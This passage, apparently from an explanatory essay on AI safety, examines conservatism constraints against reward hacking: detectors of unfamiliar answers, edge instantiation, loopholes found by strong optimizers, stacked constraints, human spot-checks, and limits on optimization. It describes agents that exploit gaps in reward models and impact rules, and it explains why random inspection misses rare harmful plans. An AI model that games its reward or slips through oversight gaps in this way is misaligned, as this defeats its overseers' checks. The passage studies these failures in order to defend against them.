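|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Varied difficult reasoning | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The small network learned only from grade-school problems. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty, so the penalty couldn't fully compensate for bad scores.

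In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer hadn't followed the required format. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. The penalty favors familiar-looking answers, so it may have been detecting the format in these cases. That helps when wrong answers look unusual, but it gives little protection against a wrong answer in a familiar format.

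A designer can't judge a detector of unfamiliar answers by how well it models familiar data. When Yu and colleagues used a larger network, the reconstruction error fell from 0.242 to 0.127, but final accuracy fell from 82.2% to 80.2%, because the larger network could also reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers.

### Harmful extremes inside the boundary

Suppose ten preservatives each occur in burritos in amounts from 0 to 10 milligrams, and a total above 80 milligrams is harmful. If the amounts vary independently and evenly over these ranges, only about 0.03% of burritos exceed the limit, so several hundred examples may well include no harmful ones. But a box around the examples limits each preservative separately, and its upper corner allows a total of nearly 100 milligrams. An agent that maximizes the burrito's shelf life will choose that corner.

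The floor doesn't apply because the burrito is inside the boundary, and each ingredient passes a familiarity test. The boundary would also have to limit the total, but the designer may not know that the total matters. The agent could instead pick a random burrito inside the boundary, which would reduce the risk to about 0.03% but give up some shelf life.

Arbital calls this kind of failure edge instantiation. Yudkowsky suggests there that an agent might avoid it by staying near the centre of the cases people have approved. In the example, a burrito with 5 milligrams of each preservative would have a safe total of 50. This works only if the agent treats closeness to the centre as part of its goal. If it treats the boundary as a yes-or-no test, it will still move to the corner for any gain in shelf life.

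### Whether the constraint must have no loopholes

A powerful optimizer may find dangerous cases inside the boundary, so Yudkowsky warns on Arbital that a conservatism constraint must have no loopholes if an agent's safety depends on it. He concedes that the basic idea may be simple enough to have none, but the tests of detectors and reward models give little reason to expect this of current methods.

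A loophole matters more when the search is stronger. Suppose a constraint wrongly accepts one harmful plan in a million. An agent that considers 100 harmful plans has a 0.01% chance of finding one that passes, while an agent that considers ten million is almost certain to find one. Consistent with this, the pessimistic rules tested by Coste and colleagues prevented overoptimization with best-of-N, but not under the stronger pressure of reinforcement learning unless the extra penalty was added.

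One reply is to combine constraints or readings with different weaknesses. If a second constraint also misses one harmful plan in a million, and its errors are independent of the first's, only one harmful plan in a trillion passes both. Yudkowsky suggests that conservatism could similarly catch plans that another safeguard misses. In his example, an AI exploits a loophole in a rule that limits its impact, and plans to turn all matter within reach into pink-painted cars. Disassembling stars for materials would be an unusual step, so a conservative planner wouldn't take it automatically. But the one-in-a-trillion figure depends on independent errors, and the errors of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models weren't independent even when the models had different pretraining.

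Human checks can reveal errors every automatic reading shares, as they did with the lists and the overlong summaries. Those errors were easy to find because they were common and did no lasting damage. If people inspect a random 1% of an agent's plans, they will soon notice a fault in half of them, but a harmful plan that occurs only once has a 99% chance of escaping inspection. Checking only the steps the agent flags as unusual misses any harmful step that its detector classifies as familiar. People are also unreliable judges. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates of only 60% to 75% between people comparing answers.

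Limiting the optimization is a stronger reply because the designer doesn't have to know where the loopholes are. InferenceTimePessimism limits how much more likely any answer can become, including answers that exploit an unknown error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which too much optimization of an imperfect reward must reduce performance, and introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the best place to stop.

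But the limit is relative to how often harmful options occur without optimization. In the example with worthless answers, the agent had a 0.06% chance of returning one. Over 10,000 separate questions, it would have a 99.8% chance of returning at least one. That may be acceptable for homework answers, but not if a single bad choice causes permanent harm. Without optimization the chance would still be 63%, so an agent that makes many irreversible choices also needs a source of plans that very rarely produces harmful ones.
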